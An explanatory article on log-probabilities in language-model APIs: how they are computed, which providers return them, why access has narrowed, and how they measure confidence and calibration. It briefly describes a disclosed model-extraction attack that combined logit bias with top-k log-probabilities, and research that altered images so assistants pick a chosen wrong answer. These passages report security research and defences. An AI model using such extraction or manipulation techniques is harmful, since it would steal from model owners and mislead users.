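# Access to language models' log-probabilities: its value to research and users, and the risk of model extraction

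## What a log-probability is and what an API can return

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A token's log-probability, or "logprob", is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it based on the preceding text. Most people see only the generated text, but developers who use a model through an API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another) can sometimes get log-probabilities as well.

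Companies that sell access to models differ on whether to return log-probabilities. Researchers and customers use them to gauge how sure a model is of an answer, to sort documents, to run benchmarks, to test whether a text was in the training data, and to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model. Outsiders can also use them to infer facts about a model's parameters that its owner wants to keep secret, and to train a copy of the model.

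### From logits to log-probabilities

The last layer of a model produces one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

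Suppose a model had a vocabulary of three tokens and gave them the logits 2, 1 and 0 after the words "The train leaves at".

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| six | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| dawn | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The exponentials sum to 11.107. Each log-probability is the logit minus 2.408, the logarithm of that sum, so the log-probabilities differ from each other by the same amounts as the logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the last two columns. The log-probabilities of a full vocabulary therefore determine the logits except for one constant added to all of them.

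Sampling software often divides the logits by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. At temperature 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines log-probabilities at temperature 1. Under that definition, a user who samples at any other temperature will see tokens appear at rates that do not match the returned values.

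The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on all the text before that token. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02, and the exponential of −1.02 is 0.36 again. Logarithms also keep the values within a range that computers can store. A text of 500 tokens at probability 0.5 each has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵¹, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, but its log-probability is about −347.

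Longer texts get lower sums because they have more terms. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens to compare answers of different lengths. The three-token example then scores −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71.

### What an API can return

An API can stop at any of these points, listed from least to most:

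1. Text alone. A token that had probability 0.51 and one that had 0.99 look identical in the output.

2. The log-probability of each token in the output. This separates the two cases above. It gives no hint of what the alternatives were.

3. Top-k log-probabilities, meaning those of the k most likely tokens at each position, with k often between 5 and 20. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, has a model file a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. With k set to 2, the API returned "Art" at 97.23% and "Sports" at 1.39%. The other 1.38% belongs to tokens outside the list, and all a user can infer about any one of those is that it was no likelier than the last token shown.

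4. Prompt scoring: log-probabilities for text that the user supplies. Up to this point the user gets numbers only for what the model happened to write and its closest rivals. With prompt scoring the user can put a number on any sentence at all, such as a benchmark answer or a paragraph from a novel. In a sample output in FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, documentation from a chip maker, one prompt token has a log-probability of −11.96, about six in a million. It ranked 8,063rd at its position, so no top-20 list would have shown it.

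5. The full vector, with a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

vLLM, open-source software for running models, offers all of these through a few settings. Asking for −1 log-probabilities returns the whole vocabulary, for generated text or for the prompt. There is a halfway option too: the user can name up to 128 tokens and get scores for exactly those, which suits a task with a fixed set of labels. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, the documentation for a similar program, lists raw logits for both prompt and generated tokens. Over a full vector of log-probabilities, that adds only the missing constant at each position.

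A user with prompt scoring could assemble the full vector by appending each vocabulary token to the same context in turn and collecting the scores. The barrier is cost, since this would take one request for every token in the vocabulary.

The cut-off at k causes more trouble in practice. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts) to find out what the fine-tuning was for. The method uses only the ranking of tokens, so log-probabilities work as well as logits. But if the API returns just the top five tokens, the two models' lists may have few or none in common, which leaves little to compare. When a token is missing from the list, Chauvin and colleagues give it the lowest value listed, which is the most it could have been. In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), Braun, Grebe and colleagues count its probability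 as zero, so that their estimate is never too high. They also add up the probabilities of an answer's variants, since "B" with and without a leading space are separate tokens. They warn that an API may rescale the listed probabilities to sum to one, which in the headline example would raise "Art" from 97.23% to 98.59%.

Researchers classify access by how much of the model it exposes. Text-only access, also called black-box access, covers only generated text. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as log-probabilities, but not the weights. White-box access exposes the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while producing its output) and the gradients (how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes log-probabilities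 and logits as grey-box access, along with fine-tuning on custom data, so the term can cover more than numerical outputs.

Papers use "black-box" to mean different levels of access, so it helps to check whether a result reported under that label assumes access to text or to probabilities. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which concerns adjusting models after deployment, defines a "strict black-box" setting in which the full probability vector is available and only the logits are hidden. It classes methods that need logits, for instance to rescale the temperature, as grey-box. The two settings differ little, because the logarithm of the full probability vector equals the logits up to a constant, which softmax ignores. Anyone who has the probabilities can therefore rescale the temperature too.

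### One number in place of many samples

A user with text-only access can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same request many times and calculating the share of samples in which the token appears. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this for models whose APIs return no log-probabilities.

The cost follows from elementary statistics. Each sample is a yes or a no, with variance p(1 − p), and the average of n samples has variance p(1 − p)/n. To get the standard error down to e, a user therefore needs about

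n = p(1 − p) / e²

samples. For p = 0.8 and e = 0.05 that is 0.16/0.0025, or 64. For p = 0.0001 and an error of 10% of that value, e is 0.00001 and n comes to about a million. An API that returns the token's log-probability supplies the figure in one request.

Small samples also give very poor estimates for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.0001 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any sum of log-probabilities that includes it is also minus infinity. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is well below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always 0, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

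High probabilities also take many calls to estimate if the user needs a guarantee. Braun and colleagues alter the images in homework questions so that AI assistants pick a particular wrong answer. Because providers expose different amounts of detail, they measure how reliably this works by counting each assistant's answers over 30 calls. Even if all 30 answers are the intended one, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true probability is at least 0.905. Raising that lower bound to 0.95 requires 60 out of 60, and raising it to 0.99 requires 300 out of 300, according to their table of sample sizes.

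The saving is smaller for benchmarks. A model's score varies with which questions are in the test and which answers the model happens to produce. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a single graded answer has variance 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from sampling the answer. Using the probability of the right answer instead of a sampled answer removes the 1/6, which is the two-thirds reduction that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives. Resampling answers can only approach this reduction. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

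A single log-probability can replace many samples when the event is a particular token or string, but not directly when the event is a broad class of outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how likely a query was to draw dangerous chemical instructions out of a model. Computing the probability of one specific harmful sentence takes a single forward pass (one run of the model over the text). But they cared about the probability of any useful instructions, in whatever words, and estimating that takes repeated sampling. They understandably used the single-sentence probability for most of their experiments, as they generated 100,000 queries per substance and a million samples for each would have meant a hundred billion outputs. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language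 Models*, where they ask how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Many different strings would qualify, and plain sampling almost never produces one, so they sample from a distribution tilted towards such text and then correct for the tilt.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the log-probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning, which will differ in the next run. A user who wants the overall probability of that answer therefore has to sample more runs.

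### Why identical requests return different values

An API can return slightly different log-probabilities for the same prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the log-probability of each candidate token varied around its average. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and the order on a graphics processor depends on which other users' requests it is handling at the same time. Successive requests may also go to different machines. The random draw of a token does not cause the variation, because it happens after the model has computed the probabilities.

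*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities varied over 50 identical runs on several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For about 90% of the top-ten token probabilities, the highest and lowest readings differed by less than 0.01%. For roughly 1%, the difference reached 5%. The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most tokens in a top-ten list have probabilities near zero, which leaves little room for variation. The large differences occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Each model also ran on a single processor, so results from a commercial service that uses many processors may well vary more.

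Softmax explains the pattern. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the same variation changes some probabilities much more than others. With only two tokens and equal logits, raising one logit by 0.1 moves that token's probability from 0.500 to 0.525. If the logits differ by 5, raising the larger one by 0.1 moves its token's probability only from 0.9933 to 0.9939. A rare token's log-probability, however, changes by almost the full shift in its logit. For a token with probability 0.0001, a shift of 0.1 changes the probability by about 10%, the same relative error as estimating it from a million samples.

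Averaging the probabilities from several requests helps, and it usually takes far fewer requests than counting. But Braun and colleagues' formal bound for averaged probabilities, which holds however much they vary between requests, subtracts 0.22 from the average at 30 requests. That is worse than the bound from counting 30 hits out of 30.

### A probable token and a true claim

A log-probability describes what text is likely to come next. In the same tutorial, OpenAI gave a model an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether it contained enough information to fully answer certain questions. For a question the article only partly covered, the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI concludes that the probability measures the model's certainty in its answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

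Low probabilities can also mislead. In another of the tutorial's examples, a model asked to complete "My least favorite TV show" gave 49.25% to "is" and 49.25% to "My", which starts the sentence over. The even split reflects only these two ways of laying out the reply. Similarly, a model may spread its probability over several wordings of one fact, so that each wording scores low.

Custers and Aslansefat do not treat log-probabilities as chances of success, because a model can give high likelihood to fluent but wrong text. They first use runs with known outcomes to fit a function that converts the scores into success rates. Calibration, or how closely the raw scores match those rates, varies with the model and the task.

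## Which providers return log-probabilities

OpenAI and Google used to return log-probabilities from their main models but have since cut back. OpenAI does not return them for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and users report that Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return them either. Anthropic had not offered them for its Claude models as of 2025, while xAI returned them for every Grok model that researchers could access that year. Some companies that host open-weight models also return them. Providers seldom announced changes, so many of the dates below come from users' posts on developer forums.

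### OpenAI up to 2024

OpenAI's API for GPT-3, which opened in 2020, could return the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. Developers could also score a prompt by having the API repeat it with each token's log-probability. OpenAI released its first chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in March 2023 without either feature.

Log-probabilities returned on 15 December 2023, when OpenAI added them to the interface for chat models, according to its *Changelog* (2026). They covered only the tokens a model generated, so prompt scoring did not return.

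At first, developers could combine log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. In the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one user explained that a bias of −100 would push a token off the list of top tokens and let others take its place. Another user found that this had stopped working as of about 4 March 2024, but that they could now see the top 20 tokens instead of the top 5.

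The following week, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which showed how to recover some of a model's parameters by combining the two features. They had warned the companies beforehand, and they report that OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the change. OpenAI blocked the combination the attack relied on but continued to return log-probabilities, with more per token than before.

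### Reasoning models and the GPT-5 series

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI hides those steps from the user. A developer who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini had to delete the setting that requests log-probabilities, and started the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* A contributor to the thread wrote that no reasoning model since o1-preview had returned log-probabilities. OpenAI still returned them for GPT-4.1, a model without hidden reasoning released in April 2025.

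GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, could run as either kind of model because developers could switch its reasoning on or off. The default setting, "none", turned it off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept requests for log-probabilities only when reasoning is set to "none". At any other setting, the API returns an error, as it does for any such request to the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

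Users' reports seem to contradict this. Some developers got log-probabilities from these models with reasoning off, while others got errors or empty lists and wondered if OpenAI had removed the feature. Most of the conflict disappears once the exact requests are compared:

- **Asking in only one place.** OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, has one setting for how many alternatives to list and another for whether to include log-probabilities at all. A user who tested four models in March 2026, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that the first setting alone produced a normal reply with no numbers in it.

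- **Asking for two or more alternatives.** In the same tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, but failed with a server error when asked for two. A later post in the thread reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

- **Asking for structured output.** Developers can require a reply to follow a fixed data format. In January 2026 a developer posting in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got nine log-probabilities for a plain reply from GPT-5.1 and none once the format was fixed. GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases.

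The error messages suggest that the failures in March 2026 were faults and not a decision to withdraw the feature. The API returned a generic server error with a suggestion to retry. When OpenAI refuses such a request, the API gives the reason, for example that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". So OpenAI did support log-probabilities on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, but the feature was unreliable, and a developer whose only attempt failed could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had removed it.

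### Google

Google's record is harder to reconstruct because access to log-probabilities varied by model, date and service. Developers could use either the Gemini API, which is simpler, or Vertex AI, which is part of Google's cloud platform.

Early access to Gemini's log-probabilities came with a daily quota. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer needed confidence scores for particular fields in a document but at first found only an average over the whole output. Gemini 1.5 Flash then returned values for individual tokens, but after three calls the API rejected further requests until the next day. Another user of the same model got a message that it did not support log-probabilities. A third got them working on Gemini 2.0 Flash but also reached the quota quite early.

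The Gemini API stopped returning log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash around 24 October 2025. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describe code that worked one day and failed the next, and none could find an announcement. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned them. One user then got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI, another Google service.

Vertex AI also stopped returning log-probabilities for some Gemini models in the first months of 2026. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for them from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked until the day of the post. A second user confirmed this and later added that "2.5" had stopped too.

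That last report conflicts with a later one. By August 2026, a developer posting as J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* could get no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash on either service, but said Gemini 2.5 Flash worked perfectly. Google may have restored access to the older generation, or the earlier user may have meant Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is less doubt about the newer models. When J_Kvt asked whether the absence was a bug or a decision, someone replied that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The reply reads like one from Google staff, but nothing in it identifies the writer's employer. The writer did not say whether future models would return log-probabilities.

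### Anthropic, xAI and hosts of open-weight models

Anthropic had not offered log-probabilities through its public API, so it had none to withdraw. By contrast, Chauvin and colleagues found that all the xAI models they could access in 2025 returned log-probabilities, with eight values per token.

They found this while testing OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 60 providers. OpenRouter listed 813 endpoints, each being one model served by one provider. The researchers sent each endpoint the prompt "x", asked for one token in reply, and got a valid answer from 710. They then repeated the request with log-probabilities switched on, and 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure gave five values per token, and all the others except xAI gave 20.

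The 23% is a share of endpoints, not of models or of use, so an open-weight model served by six companies counts six times, and a little-used endpoint counts as much as a popular one. The test may also have missed some endpoints that return log-probabilities. Since 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter have rejected requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output, so a one-token request to them fails whether or not they would return log-probabilities.

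Most of the endpoints that return log-probabilities seem to serve open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues recorded log-probabilities every hour from 189 endpoints run by ten providers. OpenAI, Azure and xAI accounted for 37 of these. The other 152, about 80%, belonged to DeepSeek and to hosting companies such as Chutes and Nebius, which mainly serve open-weight models. Neither Google nor Anthropic was among the ten. Log-probabilities are therefore easiest to buy for open-weight models, even though anyone with suitable hardware can compute them for those models without an API.

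### Current models

OpenAI's support for log-probabilities now depends on whether a model can run without reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Changelog* stated that the model does not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probabilities setting from any request that uses reasoning. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models return none. They can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, which implies that these models still return log-probabilities with reasoning off, although OpenAI does not say so outright. If they do, developers who upgraded from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, lost access to log-probabilities.

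GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, probably don't return log-probabilities, since their direct predecessors didn't and the changelog entry for the new models doesn't mention them. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the Responses API, allows up to 20 alternatives per token, and its sample reply names GPT-6.2 Astra and has a field for log-probabilities. The sample is weak evidence that the model returns them, because it shows every field the interface can return, filled with placeholders. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the equivalent page for the older interface, also warns that support for settings differs between models.

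| Models | Log-probabilities in December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI's statement |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's rule on reasoning |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently yes, with reasoning off | Implied by the same rule |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Probably not | Inferred from their predecessors |
| Gemini 3, 3.1 and 3.6 | No | Forum reply and user reports |
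| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | The forum reply covered only 3.X models |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unconfirmed, probably not | Anthropic's practice up to 2025 |
| Current Grok models | Unconfirmed | All reachable xAI models returned them in 2025 |
| Open-weight models | Depends on the host | Always available to those who run the model themselves |

### Stated and possible reasons

Only the 2024 changes have a documented reason, which is the attack that Carlini and colleagues disclosed. OpenAI lists log-probabilities among the settings its newer models do not support but does not explain why. The reply about Gemini 3 contains no explanation either, so any reason suggested for either case is inference.

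Fear of extraction could still be a motive, but it does not fit OpenAI's rule very well. GPT-5.2 presumably runs on the same weights whether reasoning is on or off, so anyone trying to recover its parameters could switch reasoning off and collect the log-probabilities. Withholding them only when reasoning is on therefore does little to protect the weights. It might do more to protect the model's reasoning ability, because a competitor training a copy would want the answers that follow reasoning. Google left a similar gap when it withdrew log-probabilities in October 2025, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still returned them through Vertex AI.

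Another possible explanation is that OpenAI thought log-probabilities would mislead people when a model's reasoning is hidden. A model that has already settled on answer B in steps the user cannot see may then write "B" with a probability near 1, even if those steps left the answer in doubt. But this would not fully explain the gap if the contributor who traced it back to o1-preview is also right that GPT-5's chat variant, which does not reason, returned no log-probabilities.

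The same contributor guessed at an engineering reason, which was that OpenAI calculates the values it shows separately in order to hide special tokens from users. This is unconfirmed, but the faults of early 2026 show that the feature took work to maintain. It broke on several new models and when used with structured output, while ordinary text generation kept working.

OpenAI may also have wanted a simpler product. GPT-6 Astra dropped log-probabilities together with custom values for temperature and for top_p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens. GPT-5.2 had already placed the same restriction on all three. Temperature and top_p don't return extra numbers to the user, so a wish to keep the model's probabilities secret would not by itself explain why OpenAI removed all three together. A decision to retire low-level controls would explain it, as would a technical difficulty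 in supporting them alongside reasoning. There is no such pattern for Gemini 3. The reply that the absence of log-probabilities was intended rules out a fault but is compatible with any of these motives.

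## Token probabilities as a measure of confidence

Someone who puts a question to a model usually wants to know how likely the answer is to be true, whereas a log-probability measures how likely the model was to use that exact wording. Between the two lies the probability of the answer's meaning, however the model phrases it. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives complete replies these probabilities:

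| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 |
| Canberra | 0.22 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.18 |
| All other replies | 0.10 |

The most likely single wording is "Sydney", at 0.30, but the most likely meaning is Canberra, whose different wordings add up to 0.60, with none above 0.22. We can read 0.60 as the chance that Canberra is right only if, across many questions where the model gives one meaning a probability of 0.60, that meaning is right 60% of the time.

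The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the replies that express it, which are too many to list. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated it by sampling 50 replies to each question and grouping them by meaning. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers disagree, starts from the same kind of grouping. A method that needs less computation is to show the model lettered options, so that its whole answer is one token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, argue that the model has to see the options first. Otherwise it splits probability between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Much of the evidence on token probabilities as a measure of confidence therefore comes from multiple-choice tests, and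 it applies only partly to free text.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n in the bin:

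ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented case with 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.195, which is poor, meaning that confidence is about 20 points too high on average. Yet the scores separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing the three confidence levels with 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 would bring the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.82, because the order of the answers would stay the same. If every answer instead had a confidence of 0.64,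 the overall share right, the ECE would also be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because the scores would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it reflects both faults. It is 0.21 for the original scores, 0.15 for the corrected ones and 0.23 for the constant.

Real models can also have similar AUROCs but very different ECEs. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open-weight models on seven tasks. Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.829 and an ECE of 0.255 on trivia questions. GLM4 9B had almost the same AUROC, 0.827, but an ECE of 0.016 on a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

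Someone deciding which answers to check first needs confidence scores only to rank the answers. Xie and colleagues had a model look up documents only when its confidence was low, and got 95% of the possible accuracy gain on trivia questions from 58% of the lookups. Calibration matters when a decision uses the number itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels a customer's message "billing issue" with confidence 0.94. If labels with that confidence are right only 70% of the time, any rule that relies on the number will make systematic errors.

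ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare because Kadavath and colleagues count only the option the model favours, while other papers count all the options. Suppose a model gives its favourite of four options a probability of 95% and is right 75% of the time. The gap for the favourite is 20 points. The other three options share 5% of the probability but together are right 25% of the time, an average gap of about 7 points per option. The ECE is therefore 0.20 if only the favourite is counted and 0.10 if all four options are.

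### Turning token probabilities into a score

**Length-normalised likelihood**, the average log-probability per token, carries the same information as perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The average can hide a single uncertain token. If a model writes a year digit by digit with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.55 and 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.85, but the year is wrong if the third digit is wrong. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the lowest token probability instead, here 0.55. It also warns that multiplying the probabilities can hide an uncertain digit. This seems mistaken, because the product (here 0.53) is never larger than the lowest probability.

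**Token entropy** takes in the alternatives as well as the token the model chose:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to "noon", "six" and "dawn", the entropy is 0.83, compared with a maximum of 1.10 when all three tokens are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.11. Calculating entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so a user who sees only the top 20 has to ignore or guess at the rest.

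Averaging entropy over a long answer mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about wording. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) collected the tokens that nine models often gave low probability while reasoning. Some were words of doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". Others were "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which the model could have replaced with any of several words without changing the argument.

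**The probability of "True"**, or P(True), gets around wording by asking a second question. Kadavath and colleagues did it in these steps:

1. The model answers the question in its own words.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
3. The probability of "(A)" is the confidence score.

Here the model is asked whether an answer is true, and it replies with a single letter. The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. With no examples in the prompt, its scores bunched around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding 20 worked examples made calibration reasonably good but improved the AUROC much less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more on short answers than on code or mathematics. Models of every size judged smaller models'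 answers more accurately than they judged their own.

Xie and colleagues use a shorter version. They ask the model "Is this answer correct?", let it write one token, and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has 0.60 and "No" has 0.10, the score is 0.86. Dividing label probabilities in the same way in classification tasks raised AUROC by up to 33%. The method requires the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens.

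Small choices in such formulas can matter. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "True" and all that mean "False", and take the difference as the model's certainty. But they set certainty to 1 whenever the two most likely tokens have the same meaning. If "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21, their rule gives a certainty of 1 even though the probabilities split 55 to 45.

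### How post-training affects calibration

A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, but often makes its probabilities a worse measure of confidence. The best-known evidence is two charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one for the base model and one for the post-trained model. They plot the log-probabilities of the options A to D against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The report describes the base model as "highly calibrated" and says post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

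Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem a year earlier in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. They largely fixed it on three different tests by raising the temperature to 2.5 for all of them. If two options have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, that temperature lowers the first to 0.80. Users with access to log-probabilities can make this correction themselves. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can undo.

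The objective of training explains most of the damage. Suppose that for a certain kind of question "yes" is right 60% of the time and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it says "yes" with probability p, then:

- Predicting text maximises 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6.
- A reward of 1 for each right answer averages 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1.

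Text prediction therefore pushes the probability towards the true frequency, while the reward pushes it to certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about text prediction from tokens to meanings. If a base model were 70% confident in its most likely meanings but right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by shifting some probability away from them, and training should already have made such an easy improvement.

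Their experiments mostly support this. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated over meanings when they answered without reasoning first. Many post-trained models were overconfident. One comparison followed Mistral 7B through two stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict text, left it fairly well calibrated. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, made its calibration much worse.

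*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change on MMLU for six more recent models, calculating expected calibration error (ECE) over all four answer options.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
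| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose and calibration fell in every case. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, the researchers also ran the assistants on the plain prompt used for the base models. ECE rose by 16 points on average, 13 from training and 3 from the chat format. Calibration fell less for the larger model in each family, which may be a good sign for still larger models, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

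Asking a model whether an answer is true has the same problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for P(True) on each of the four options in turn, the ECE for Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.02 in the base model to 0.65 in the assistant version. A model that called every option true with complete certainty would have an ECE of 0.75. Part of the cause is where the answer appears in the conversation. P(True) was 16 points higher on average when an answer was in the assistant's turn than when the same answer was in the user's. Moving it to the user's turn cut the ECE by 0.10 on average without extra computation, although it made almost no difference for Qwen3 4B.

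Damage on this scale can be avoided. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GLM4 9B had an ECE below 0.09 on all four classification tasks, though it did worse when judging its own free-text answers. They also gave Qwen3 4B a further round of supervised fine-tuning, which cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so this shows that a developer can restore calibration on known tasks, but not whether the improvement would carry over to new ones.

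Developers have had little incentive to try. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Without log-probabilities, outsiders can't repeat the comparison on GPT-6 Astra.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model's overall probability for an answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning it might have written:

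P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer, given the chain)

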